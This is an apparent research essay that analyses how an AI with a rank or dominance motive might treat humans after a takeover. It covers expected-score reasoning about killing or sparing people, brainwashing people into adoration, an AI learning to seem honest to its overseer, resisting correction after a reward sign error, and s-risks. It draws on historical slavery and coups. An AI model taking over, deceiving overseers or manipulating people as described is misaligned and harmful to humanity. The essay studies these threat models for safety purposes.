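An AI that wanted as many subordinates as possible would try to keep everyone alive and increase the population. It would therefore have reason to cure diseases, ban contraception and found human colonies on other planets. It might kill a rebel to stop a revolt from spreading, but it would regard even that death as a loss.

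An AI that wanted only to have nobody above it would score the same in all three cases, because neither a dead human nor an obedient one outranks it. But a living human might some day. If the survivors had a probability p of overthrowing the AI, its expected score would be 1 − p if it spared them and 1 if it killed them, so even a tiny p would favour killing. If p were as small as Christiano's estimate of well below one in a billion, this would be a very weak reason to kill, but the AI's desire for rank would give it no reason to spare anyone.

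People's lives would then depend on the same slight kindness or hope of trade that might persuade an indifferent AI to spare them. They might be safer in one respect, since this AI would not want endless computer chips and could leave the farmland alone. But it might want a vast arsenal in case it met aliens who could outrank it, and building the arsenal could use up resources people need to survive.

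The remaining goal is a high share of agents below it. The total number of agents is N + 1 because the AI counts itself. On its own it would score 0, so it does need somebody. One subordinate would raise the score to 0.5, nine would raise it to 0.9, and a thousand would raise it to 0.999. The rest of humanity, nearly eight billion people, could add no more than

1 − 1000/1001 ≈ 0.000999

Suppose that keeping the rest would also create a chance of a revolt that left the AI with a score of 0, and that the thousand on their own would pose no threat. The AI would then keep everyone only if the chance of revolt was less than about one in a thousand. An AI that had only just won, and whose enemies still had weapons, might think the risk was higher than that. One that accepted Christiano's figure would keep everyone, unless it had another use for the resources. If the choice was between keeping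 a million subordinates and keeping everyone, the AI would keep everyone only if the rest added less than about a one-in-a-million chance of revolt.

An AI that kept only a thousand humans alive would preserve the species but kill more than 99.9999% of its members. This would count as survival in the comparison between the two motives, and so favour the rank motive, even though almost as many people would die as under an AI that spared nobody.

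### What else could serve as a subordinate

The example included only humans and the AI. If there were other agents, even an AI that wanted as many subordinates as possible could turn against people. Suppose it could run ten obedient digital minds on the resources that keep one person alive. Replacing all 8 billion people would then give it 80 billion subordinates. Whether it did this would depend on whether it cared about ranking above digital minds.

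The AI could most easily make copies of itself, but an exact copy would have the same abilities and the same desire for rank, so it would be a rival. The AI could remove that desire before switching the copy on. The result would be closer to a newly designed mind, and the AI could make such minds as clever, submissive and numerous as it liked.

Whether minds built to order would satisfy an AI depends on how it picks out other agents. Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AGI safe, raises this problem about sympathy in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He thinks people have innate ways of detecting other people, which respond to cues such as faces, gaits, the sound of speech and soft touch. These reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but people differ on whether the feelings of flies matter. Byrnes worries that an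 AGI with similar detectors could draw the line in the wrong place. It might care as little about humans as humans care about bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

In Byrnes's theory, people's sympathy and their desire for status come from closely related mechanisms, so a rank motive might be prone to the same mistakes as sympathy. An AI that made the teddy-bear mistake could be happy ruling over puppets and would not need people. If it made the other mistake, it would get no more satisfaction from outranking humans than people get from outranking bacteria. This second mistake could develop gradually as the AI became more capable. Soon after its victory, the AI might still think of humans as beaten opponents, but a thousand years later it might see them more as part of its surroundings, and it would then treat them as an indifferent AI would.

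The AI's line between those who count and those who don't could also move. Byrnes describes people who think of bees as automatons until they read a blog post, or until their friends start to care about bees. He also thinks people decide whether to empathise with someone partly by which choice feels better, without noticing that they are deciding. An AI's view of humans could change in a similar way, in either direction. If it found ruling people tiresome and ruling its own creations pleasant, it might come to believe that only the creations counted.

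A defeated rival AI might be a more satisfying subordinate than humans. A grandmaster takes little pride in beating a child at chess, and by Kojève's standard, recognition from a rival that came close to winning would be worth more than recognition from a species that never had a chance. But the rival would also be more dangerous to keep, while humans are weak enough to be safe subjects.

The AI could also upload people and discard their bodies. The uploads would remember when humans ran the world, and they would take fewer resources to keep than living people. If the AI only wanted many subjects, it could copy one submissive upload a billion times, so even an AI that insisted on human subjects would not have to keep many different humans.

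### Humans altered to admire the AI

The AI could also keep people alive but change them. Byrnes discusses this in an imaginary dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, who represent two sides of his own thinking. They argue about what he calls Approval Reward, an innate drive that makes us feel good when someone we like or admire thinks well of us. He believes this drive is behind much decent human behaviour, such as following norms and being helpful. The pessimist suspects that it works only between people of similar power, who can catch and shame each other, and that it would fail in a superintelligence.

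The pessimist starts from a popular theory that people mostly act to increase their future prestige. The pessimist thinks the theory explains less than its supporters believe, but that the motive is real and sometimes very important. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence that wanted humans to admire it would brainwash them into adoring fans, then alter their brains so that they could feel "astronomical, hitherto-impossible levels of adulation". Once everyone adored the AI as much as a human brain allowed, it could get more adoration from them only by changing what their brains could do.

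Byrnes has the pessimist make this speech, but he makes a similar prediction in his own voice. He expects an AGI that single-mindedly wanted humans to be pleased with its answers in the long term to try to take over the world and brainwash them.

The AI in the pessimist's speech would not leave people free to withhold their admiration, because it cares how much they admire it and not how they came to do so. Hegel's lord would find such admiration worthless, but he also spoiled the recognition he was fighting for, so an AI might still pursue a hollow victory.

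Rewiring everyone to feel adulation for the AI would already count as extinction under Greenblatt's definition, and even the rewired humans might not last. An AI willing to redesign the brain for adulation would have little reason to keep the parts that deal with walking, digestion or remembering one's children. It might eventually replace these humans with something that felt more adulation for the same energy, and *AI 2027* ends with similar creatures.

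The optimist agrees that a desire for approval can lead to such plans but thinks it also produces pride, which works differently. People can care about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character without trying to brainwash the character into liking them. When the pessimist objects that some people write stories in which a fictional hero compliments them, the optimist replies that this is very uncommon. More generally, the optimist claims that an agent with desires about the future, such as having many admirers, could also have desires about what sort of agent to be. An agent with both might not grab power and manipulate people the way an agent concerned only with outcomes would.

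The optimist's main example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. The pessimist infers that an AI clever enough to be certain it wouldn't be caught would have nothing to stop it from lying. But Byrnes worries about being caught even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and he hardly minds annoying people in public if he is confident that he is right. The optimist concludes that Byrnes is mostly protecting his picture of himself as an honest person, which a secret lie could also damage.

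The pessimist doubts that this kind of pride would last without real people to keep it in check, since people with unchecked power tend to start behaving badly. The optimist answers that Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore, had plenty of power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if humans do need such checks, programmers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it. Byrnes himself concludes that some motives of this kind would withstand an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of set-up, and not automatically.

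Pride could protect people even from an AI that had no desire for subjects. An AI that was proud of its honesty would avoid manipulating people because it thought doing so was beneath it, whether or not it wanted their applause. But it wouldn't need living people if it could be content with how it would look to an imaginary audience. Whether it kept them alive would then depend on what it was proud of. It would have a reason to if it was proud of treating the weak well, but not if it was proud of being cleverer than anyone who had ever lived.

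The AI might instead care about the approval of particular people. Byrnes thinks programmers could choose whose approval a brain-like AGI wanted by using software that recognises those people on video. In his example, they choose a man called Hugh. The AI learns what wins Hugh's approval each time he approves of something, and Byrnes suspects it would learn to seem honest to Hugh before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest is easier to learn. He expects the AI to develop something like an ordinary human drive for status, and to happily lie, cheat and steal to impress Hugh. It would have a reason to keep Hugh alive, though perhaps not to refrain from altering his brain, and its desire for his approval would give it no direct reason to keep anyone else alive.

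### Whether it matters that humans came first

Humans made the AI, and for a time they gave it orders, graded its answers and could switch it off. No newly built mind could have that history with it. Someone promoted above a former boss may enjoy it more than being put in charge of a new recruit, and an AI might likewise get more from outranking its former superiors than from outranking something it had built to obey. Kojève's condition that recognition must come from someone worthy of giving it supports this. Humans, who once stood above the AI and could have said no to it, seem better judges of it than a servant that never had the option of refusing.

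The AI could manufacture new minds that remembered having been its creators, but it would know that the memories were false. If it wanted to rank above those who had really ranked above it, it would have a reason to keep humans alive. It would also have a reason to leave their minds largely intact, because a person brainwashed into adoring it would have little in common with the maker it had wanted to surpass.

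Not every agent that wants rank would care whether its rank was real. Some people would be ashamed to wear a medal they hadn't earned, while others buy fake followers and seem to enjoy the numbers. An AI could resemble either. If it wanted only the feeling of having outranked its makers, it could get that feeling from imitations of them, or alter itself to have the feeling all the time. Either way, it would not need real humans.

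The AI's former superiors might also be the riskiest people to keep. If humans tried to build a second superintelligence, as Soares fears, the engineers who built the first would be the best at it. An AI might therefore keep a few of them as subordinates, under close guard, and kill everyone else. A thousand subordinates would be nearly enough for an AI that wanted a high share of agents below it, and a dozen might be enough if it specifically wanted its makers below it.

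The reply would also weaken with time. A child born a century after the takeover would never have been above the AI, and would be in much the same position as a mind built to obey. If the AI wanted to rank above the particular people it had overtaken, it would have reason to keep them alive for as long as medicine allowed, even against their will, but no special reason to let them have children. If it saw the whole human species as its former superior, the children would count too, but it could keep the species going with a small breeding population.

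## The case that subjugation is the greater danger

A rank motive that makes an AI keep people alive is an advantage only if their lives are worth living. Some writers on s-risks fear an AI with nearly human goals more than one that wants paperclips or computer chips, because nearly human goals would give it a use for minds that can suffer. An AI that wanted only paperclips might kill everyone, but the dead would not suffer. On this view, a rank motive could make a takeover worse because humans would be more likely to survive it.

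### Near misses

Brian Tomasik makes this argument in five steps on his website, Reducing Suffering. He calls an AI a near miss if its makers got its goals almost right.

1. Human values are a tiny part of the range of goals an AI could have. An AI with a very different goal, such as making paperclips, would not want to create minds like ours for their own sake.
2. People who work on AI alignment try to move AI away from such goals and towards human values.
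3. An AI that came close to human values would care about minds, so it would probably create a great many of them.
4. If its makers had also got something wrong, those minds might be in a terrible state.
5. Many near misses could therefore contain far more suffering than a universe full of paperclips.

If people asked an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures and its idea of a happy mind was slightly wrong, it might build vast numbers of abnormal brains that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind in this case than if an AI aimed to cause suffering, because the suffering would be accidental. But an AI whose goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to fill the universe with these minds.

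In Tomasik's other example, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but a single error reverses it, so the AI brings about whatever humans hate most. Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic, but he gives a real case in which a small error reversed a message. In 2016, John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email saying that hackers had tried to get into his account. When an aide asked whether it was real, an IT staffer replied that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta should change his password. The staffer later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The email came from hackers, who got into the account, so the small error did more harm than gibberish would have.

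An AI could also learn human values accurately and still cause suffering, because people have sometimes cared more about other things than about preventing it. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) give the example of Victorian Londoners who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. They conclude that an AI with goals slightly different from those that would create a utopia may cause much more suffering than one with completely different goals.

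Tomasik uses a simple calculation to show how unequal the stakes can be for someone whose main concern is to prevent suffering. Suppose that the future will contain only a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering could then remove at most that millionth. But if an error with probability *p* reversed the lesson, the AI would create as much suffering as possible. Teaching it would do more harm than good if

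p > 10⁻⁶

Tomasik calls this simplistic and has no settled opinion on whether the conclusion is true. He also points out that the risk of a near miss would be highest at some intermediate level of alignment research. With no such research, AI would be too far from human values to narrowly miss them, and with perfect research it would match them exactly. Whether more research would raise or lower the risk therefore depends on whether we have passed that intermediate level.

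He is not sure that near misses are worse overall. An AI that had absorbed most human values might at least avoid creating the worst agonies, whereas one that wanted paperclips would be willing to simulate people in unbearable pain if that were useful to it. He thinks reversed values, or similar but more realistic errors, could be bad enough to outweigh this advantage even if they were very unlikely, but he says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

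### Keeping AI designs away from fates worse than death

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Yudkowsky proposed a design principle to deal with reversed values. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argued that engineers should keep their AI's design far from any design that could lead to such an outcome, so that no small error could turn the intended design into a dangerous one of this kind.

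Suppose that programmers give an AI a function V that scores every possible future according to human values, and the AI tries to maximise it. If a cosmic ray struck the AI's memory and flipped the sign of V, the AI would minimise V instead. The more accurately the programmers had described what people value, the worse the result would be. V could be dangerous even without a malfunction, because another agent could try to extort something from the AI by threatening to bring about the future with the lowest score, which would be the most effective threat.

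*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a sign error of this kind at OpenAI. Researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while reorganising the code that trained a language model. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model kept writing fluently while it was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. The people rating its text had been told to give very low marks to anything sexually explicit, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening it had to continue. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

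The incident prompted a forum user to ask, in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, whether people were right to treat such a catastrophe as wildly improbable. The incident shows that a sign error can produce the worst possible output instead of gibberish. But the researchers found the mistake once they looked, and the model could not stop them from fixing it. For a similar bug to cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to become powerful enough to resist correction before anyone noticed that it was doing the opposite of what they wanted.

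Yudkowsky considers protecting people with a decoy. Programmers could tell the AI that the worst possible event is for a meaningless code to appear on a piece of paper. If an error flipped the sign of the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with paper bearing the code, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. He thinks the simplest version would fail because the AI would realise that nobody would write the code if the AI didn't contain the instruction, and so would leave the instruction out of any successor it built.

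He prefers that early AIs contain no full description of human values, and especially not of what people dislike more than death. Programmers could build an AI for limited tasks and have it avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. If it learned from labelled examples, people could give death and everything worse than death the same label, so that it didn't learn to tell them apart. A flipped sign would then be much less likely to cause a fate worse than death, because the AI would lack the information needed to find one.

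### Whether these arguments apply to a rank motive

An AI that wanted rank could be satisfied with contented subjects as long as they stayed beneath it, whereas Yudkowsky's minimiser would go on tormenting people after they had surrendered, because their torment is part of its goal. Yudkowsky's remedy would therefore not prevent subjugation, because an AI can want to stand above people without knowing what they dislike more than death.

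A sign error could make an AI try to outrank humans if its programmers had given it the opposite goal. Suppose they wanted a humble servant and rewarded it according to how far humans ranked above it. With the sign flipped, it would try to rank as far above humans as possible. But if they had rewarded it for each human order it obeyed, the same error would make it try to obey as few as possible. It could do so by ignoring everyone, or by killing everyone who might give it an order.

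Tomasik's argument applies more directly. A paperclip maximiser doesn't need minds, but an AI that wants to outrank others needs minds to place below itself. The desire for status is also part of human nature, though few people would want an AI to have it. If programmers copied human drives and reproduced the desire for status better than the compassion that restrains it, the result would be a kind of near miss. The AI's subjects would be in a similar position to the misconfigured minds, because their suffering would be a by-product of what the AI wanted.

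How much an AI's subordinates suffered in total would depend largely on how many there were. Sotala and Gloor reserve the term s-risk for suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". An AI that ruled only the eight billion people now alive could make them all miserable without coming near that total, at least for a very long time. But Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, more than a quadrillion times the present population. An AI that wanted as many subordinates as possible would have reason to create them, and a small fraction living in agony would be enough for an s-risk.

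### Where domination turns into cruelty

The subjects would be in much more danger if the ruler valued their suffering or frustration for its own sake. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss three forms of spite in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies s-risks. An agent may want to frustrate others in general, to harm those it thinks have wronged it, or to harm members of a particular group. They separately mention excessive concern for honour or status as another preference that could make conflict more likely.

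The same kind of training could produce both spite and a desire to outrank others. Suppose two AIs compete to gather food in a simulated world. The first has 10 units and its rival has 12. The first has time either to find one more unit or to destroy three of its rival's.

| What the AI does | Its own food | Its rival's food | Reward if only first place counts | Reward if its own food counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
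| Finds one more unit | 11 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Destroys three of the rival's | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

If the programmers reward only first place, the AI does best by destroying its rival's food. Macé and colleagues worry that repeated training of this kind could produce an AI that wants to harm others as an end in itself. The training might instead produce one that wants to come first and harms others only when that helps. The two would behave the same during training, but after a complete victory only the spiteful AI would still have a reason to do harm. Macé and colleagues suggest rewarding AIs for their own results instead of their rank, which would remove the pressure towards spite in this example.

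They describe other ways spite could arise. An AI known to enjoy revenge might get its way more often because others would be afraid to cross it, and training could reward it for that. An AI could also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when they have nothing to gain, or by learning to punish in a few cases where punishment works and then applying the lesson far too widely.

Even in people, a desire to dominate is hard to separate from a desire to hurt. In her 2019 review *Sadism*, the psychologist Lucy Foulkes describes a disagreement over whether sadists act only for pleasure or also for power. She defines sadism by pleasure, partly because someone who hurts others for power may be doing it because they enjoy power. Discussing sexual crimes, she adds that signs of genuine suffering in a victim are also signs that the offender has achieved control, so it may be impossible to tell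 whether the suffering or the control arouses him.

If an AI could not tell whether its subjects had really submitted or were just pretending, it might hurt them and watch how they reacted. It would not need to do this if it could read their thoughts, so in that respect people might be safer under a more capable ruler.

An experiment with people separates the desire to dominate from the desire to hurt more clearly. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that participants could blast an opponent with white noise, and that among those who scored high on one of several "dark" personality traits, only the sadists turned up the noise once they realised the opponent wouldn't fight back. They were also the only ones willing to spend extra time and energy to blast the opponent. A ruler that wanted only submission should likewise have no reason to hurt people who had already submitted. The comparison is loose,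 however, because none of the other dark traits that psychologists usually study alongside sadism (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) is simply a desire for rank.

*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) separates sadism from behaviour that only looks sadistic. A cat that plays with an injured bird probably doesn't care that the bird is suffering, and people who enjoy a bullfight may enjoy the spectacle and feel nothing for the bull. Buhler also questions a survey item that measures sadism by asking people whether they have humiliated others to keep them in line, since people who did so may have wanted control.

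But Buhler also thinks sadism could have evolved from motives like these. Wanting an enemy to suffer may have helped people defeat and intimidate him, and wanting to hurt someone closer may have helped them dominate that person. If so, only a slight change separates human sadism from wanting something that happens to involve suffering. Revenge may have developed similarly. It can deter people from repeating the harm, yet in experimental games people take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

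The same drift could happen in an AI that kept learning from rewards after it took power. If it often hurt people to keep them obedient and found the results rewarding, it might come to want to hurt them as well as to control them. An AI that understood this danger and wanted to keep its present goals would try to prevent the change, but not out of concern for its subjects.

Even without any drift, some rank motives would require people to be badly off. Suppose an AI wants to stand as far above its subjects as possible and measures their standing by their wealth, comfort and self-respect. It can widen the gap by raising itself or by lowering them. Once it owned everything, it could hardly rise further, so it would have reason to make them poor and ashamed. It still wouldn't value their suffering for its own sake, and it would be just as pleased with subjects who were poor and ashamed but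 did not mind. An AI that only wanted to be above them, by any margin, would have no reason to widen the gap.

### Whether outcomes worse than death are a narrow target

Yudkowsky thinks that fates worse than death are much less likely than extinction. He argues that most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills us, whereas it would have to aim for a particular kind of terrible future to produce a fate worse than death. He still wants designers to stay away from such futures because they would be so bad that even a tiny probability is worth reducing, and because such a narrow target should be easy to avoid.

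*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* takes the opposite view, arguing that humans survive without flourishing in a vast range of futures. An AI with the goal of keeping humans alive could achieve it while trapping them in an unbearable existence. This is a good reason not to give an AI that goal. But the two views are compatible, because these futures can vastly outnumber the utopian ones and still be a tiny fraction of the number in which nobody survives. Many of the futures without flourishing would be dull or unfree but not worse than death.

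Counting possible futures is a poor way to estimate how likely each one is, because companies train AI on human writing and reward it for pleasing people. This training makes goals that involve humans more likely than they would be by chance. That weakens Yudkowsky's argument, but it doesn't show that those goals would include cruelty or a desire for rank.

Brennan-Marquez doubts that a misaligned, power-seeking AI would probably cause a catastrophe. He suspects that people worry about it so much because a "sadistic AGI", one that gets pleasure or utility from human suffering, is terrifying at any probability above zero. This might well explain the attention, but it doesn't show that the danger is unlikely. His suspicion also applies less well to an AI that wants rank, since it need not enjoy anyone's suffering.

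### Suffering under an AI that does not want rank

An indifferent AI could also cause enormous suffering, even if it killed every human. Sotala and Gloor suggest that it might need worker robots or digital assistants and find that the ability to feel pain, which evolved in animals for a similar purpose, was the most efficient way to guide their behaviour. The AI might have less use for workers that felt joy. Sotala and Gloor cite a theory that positive emotions lead people to play, explore and build skills and friendships, and an AI that wanted to keep control might not want its workers to do much of that.

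An indifferent AI might also simulate people to study their psychology, or simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common other civilisations are. If the simulations were detailed enough for the people and animals in them to be conscious, they could suffer as real ones do. This risk depends on which systems can suffer, which nobody knows. The simpler a system can be and still suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI would be to create huge numbers of them.

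*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, posted in March 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, focuses on humans who survive the initial takeover. It argues that, among superintelligences able to defeat humanity, the weaker ones would probably cause more suffering. A very strong one might kill everyone within hours or days, before most people understood what was happening, while a weaker one would have to fight a long war with cruder weapons.

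The author is more concerned with what a weak AI would do with people during and after the war. Humans keep animals on factory farms because they can't yet make the same products as cheaply without them. They also breed dogs into shapes that cause chronic pain, though they only want companionship or status. With much better technology, they could get all of this without animals. An AI might likewise use people for labour, or to satisfy some distorted preference about humans, until it could build something that served it better. The most dangerous AI would therefore be strong enough to win the war but still need people.

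Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, which shows how much harm can come from using other creatures without hating them. But factory farming depends on modern technology, so greater capability has so far increased this kind of suffering. The claim that it would decline at higher levels of capability is largely a prediction.

An obvious objection is that a weak AI might fail, and its failure could warn people in time to prevent a worse one. The author accepts this but replies that the argument covers only takeovers that succeed. They also conclude that delaying a takeover is worthwhile even if nobody can prevent it, because a more capable AI would probably cause less suffering. The argument concerns how capable the AI is when it turns on people, not how quickly AI improves, since a fast-improving AI could still rebel early, while it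 was fairly weak.

A commenter pointed out that the argument doesn't apply to an AI that prefers humans to suffer. The reply was that such an AI would be almost equally bad whether it started weak or strong, since a weak one would become strong and keep making humans suffer. The same could be true of an AI that insisted on outranking real humans, since it would still need humans even if it had better robots. If it replaced humans with minds it had built, those minds could suffer instead if they were conscious.

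### How bad subjugation would have to be

A rank motive could make human survival more likely and still make a takeover worse on average. To compare the two effects, let extinction count as a loss of 1 and subjugation as a loss of *s*. Suppose that an AI with a rank motive kills everyone 5% of the time and subjugates them otherwise. Its expected loss is

0.05 + 0.95s

Let *q* be the chance that an indifferent AI kills everyone, and let *d* be the loss to humanity if it doesn't. Its expected loss is

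q + (1 − q)d

The rank motive is therefore worse when

s > (q + (1 − q)d − 0.05) / 0.95

The table uses two values of *q*, 25% (Greenblatt's estimate for misaligned AIs in general) and 95% (a more pessimistic view). The remaining numbers are invented.

| Chance that the indifferent AI kills everyone | Loss if humans survive it | Its expected loss | The rank motive is worse if subjugation counts above |
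|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.97 |

If indifferent AIs usually spare people and leave them to live well, subjugation has to be only about a fifth as bad as extinction for a dominance-seeking AI to be the greater danger. If indifferent AIs nearly always kill people, subjugation has to be almost as bad as extinction. The threshold is also higher if life under an indifferent AI is a serious loss, because survivors would then have less to lose from subjugation.

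The 25% covers only extinction, and Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to die on average. If we count each death as an equal share of the loss from extinction and assume the survivors lose nothing, the indifferent AI's expected loss is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 0.47. We are still assuming the AI with a rank motive kills either everyone or nobody. If it killed everyone as often as the indifferent AI did, the threshold would be *d*, and the rank motive would be worse whenever subjugation was worse than disempowered survival.

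None of these thresholds is above 1. Someone who thinks subjugation is worse than extinction should therefore consider the rank motive worse even if an indifferent AI were certain to kill everyone. This would not hold if surviving an indifferent AI, or the suffering it caused among other minds, were also worse than human extinction.

Sotala and Gloor use a scale that shows how *s* could be more than 1. A mostly happy life counts as +1, not existing counts as 0 and a mostly unhappy life counts as −1. Suppose all eight billion people are happy now, and leave future generations aside. Extinction would take the total from 8 billion to 0. Making everyone unhappy would take it to −8 billion, a loss of 16 billion, so *s* would be 2. If half the subjects were happy and half unhappy, the total would be 0 and *s* would be 1. If the AI bred its subjects until there were 80 billion, all unhappy, the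 loss would be 88 billion and *s* would be 11.

Even if subjugation is worse than extinction, it might account for less expected harm because it is less likely. Suppose that one takeover in a hundred comes from a dominance-seeking AI and the rest come from indifferent AIs that kill everyone 25% of the time. A hundred takeovers would then lead to about 25 extinctions and one subjugation, and subjugation would have to be about 26 times as bad as extinction to contribute as much harm. If the indifferent AIs killed everyone 95% of the time, it would have to be about 99 times as bad. On Sotala and Gloor's scale, an AI would need around 200 billion miserable subjects for subjugation to be 26 times as bad as extinction. An AI that wanted as many subordinates as possible might well reach that number, but one content to rule the people now alive would not.

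## What dominant humans and animals do with those they defeat

The 5% chance that an AI with a rank motive would kill everyone was invented, and nobody can measure the real chance. But people and other animals compete for rank, and there are records of how some winners treated the losers. If wanting rank gives winners a strong reason to keep losers alive, those records should show it.

A human conqueror may enjoy the deference of the people he defeats, but he usually also wants their crops, their taxes and their sons for his army. Those would be reason enough to spare them, so it is hard to tell whether he would have done so for deference alone. We can learn most about an AI from cases in which the losers had little use beyond their deference.

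### Slavery in place of death

*Slavery and Social Death*, by the sociologist Orlando Patterson (1982), provides the best historical support for the idea that those who dominate others keep them alive. Patterson compared slaveholding societies around the world and argued that slavery always began, in fact or in people's minds, as a substitute for death. The typical slave was a prisoner of war whom the victor could have killed. Others had committed a capital crime or would otherwise have starved. But the master had only suspended the execution, and the slave stayed alive only as long as he accepted that he was powerless.

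Patterson thinks masters enjoyed owning slaves less for the profit than for having another human being who lived only to embody their power. He adds that in many societies people kept slaves for honour alone.

This would be strong evidence if we knew what share of defeated people their conquerors spared, but a history of slavery covers only those who survived. According to Thucydides, when the Athenians captured the island of Melos in 416 BC, they killed the grown men and enslaved the women and children. The Athenians spared the people who were least able to fight back. Someone who studied only the enslaved Melians would overlook the men who were killed and conclude that slavery had saved all the Melians.

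Masters could never be sure that their slaves had stopped resisting. Vincent Brown's *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery* describes the death of a woman on a slave ship in 1786. The other captives greatly admired her, and the crew caused a minor political tumult by herding the women below decks before they could see her body go into the water. These captives had lost their homes and every legal right, but they could still act together.

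### How many people coups kill

Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths in an AI takeover relies partly on coups, which typically kill only a small fraction of a country's people. A commenter on his notes saw little hope in this, because coup leaders generally need humans to rule over and an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt replied that some coup leaders need very few people, since a country that lives off its minerals can do without most of its citizens. He accepted that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a general, but he still thought that coups were surprisingly bloodless and that avoiding bloodshed was often the best strategy for coup leaders. Another reader objected that he was confusing control of the government with control of the people. On this view, coup leaders hold back because they want to rule the people, and each death leaves them fewer to rule.

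The figures support Greenblatt on how bloody coups are. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, collected data on 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and reports that just under half involved any deaths. Coups against military rulers were less violent than coups against civilian dictators. Her explanation is that a military ruler can better judge whether a coup will succeed and tends to fare better after losing power, so he has less reason to do whatever it takes to stay in power. If she is right, the death toll depends partly on how much the losers fear defeat. People who believed that an AI meant to kill or enslave them would fear defeat a great deal.

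Coups may also kill so few people because of how they are defined. Powell and Thyne, whose dataset is widely used, define a coup as an attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. The plotters have to defeat a president and his guards, and most people can go to work the next day. An AI that seized power from all humans would have to defeat, or at least outmanoeuvre, a much larger group.

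The bloodiest seizures of power often fall outside the definition of a coup. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) excludes foreign invasions, social revolutions and rebel victories in civil wars. It lists the Khmer Rouge's 1975 victory in Cambodia separately, as a rebel victory. The Khmer Rouge's leaders had wanted to rule Cambodia's people, and around a fifth of those people died in the next four years.

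A count of deaths in the coup itself also leaves out later killings. Political scientists compared how many civilians the state killed in the twelve months before and after 49 coup attempts since 1989. They found that the killing declined in only one case, while violence increased in many. Failed coups can be worse still. De Bruin (2016), in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, writes that about a quarter of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup.

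### Whether the winner wants labour or land

Greenblatt's mineral states are a partial test of whether rulers spare only the people they need. Their rulers do not need most of their citizens, but do not usually exterminate them. The test is only partial because these rulers still need soldiers and miners, and a massacre might provoke a revolt or an invasion. A poor farmer in a distant province also uses very little that the ruler wants, so a harder test would be how rulers treat farmers who live on top of the oil.

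The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that the fate of colonised people depended on whether colonisers wanted their labour or their land. Plantation owners in the American South wanted more slaves for their labour, whereas settlers wanted land, and the people already living on it were in the way.

Wolfe found the same contrast in American ideas about race. White Americans treated anyone with a known African ancestor as black, so the child of a slave and her owner became another slave. But they regarded Native Americans as less Indian the more white ancestors they had, which reduced the number of people with a claim to the land. White Americans placed both groups beneath themselves, so a desire for superiority can't explain why they wanted one group to grow and the other to disappear.

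Wolfe's term "elimination" covers more than killing. Settlers also drove people out, split tribal land into private plots and took children away to raise them as whites. His contrast is simplified, because Spanish colonists forced native people to work in silver mines, and diseases from Europe killed many people the colonists would have preferred to keep as workers. But it shows that people who enjoy ranking above others may still get rid of them to get something they want more. An AI that wanted both human subjects and endless computer chips would face the same choice between keeping people and getting rid of them.

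### Captives kept for honour

If a captive did no useful work, his captor must have had some other reason to feed him. Patterson's clearest example is the Tupinambá, who lived on the coast of Brazil when Europeans arrived. He writes that they had no economic motive for taking captives and kept them only to display the captor's courage in war and, eventually, to kill and eat them. The killing could come as long as fifteen years after capture. Until then, the captive served his captor without a guard, since his own people would not take him back if he escaped.

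Hans Staden, a German gunner whom the Tupinambá captured in the 1550s, was held for less time, over nine months according to Whitehead, and got home to write about it. *Christianity and Cannibalism* quotes his report that his captors wanted to take revenge on him for their father, whom the Portuguese had killed. Historians rely heavily on accounts like Staden's, but *Hans Staden's Captive Soul* (Martel) leaves open whether the cannibalism in them was real or rumoured. Fausto (1992), in *Fragmentos de história e cultura Tupinambá*, thinks the European chroniclers agree well enough to justify some confidence, but warns against reading them uncritically.

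It is also doubtful that the Tupinambá kept captives mainly to outrank them. Agnolin reports in *Antropofagia ritual e identidade cultural entre os Tupinambá* that they told Europeans they went to war only to avenge dead relatives. Fausto writes that they expected men who had killed to reach a land of plenty and immortality after death. He also reproduces a picture in which Staden tries to treat a sick captive by bleeding him, while the captors decide to kill and eat the man before his illness kills him. If they had only wanted a living inferior, they would have had no reason to hurry, so they seem to have cared about killing him themselves.

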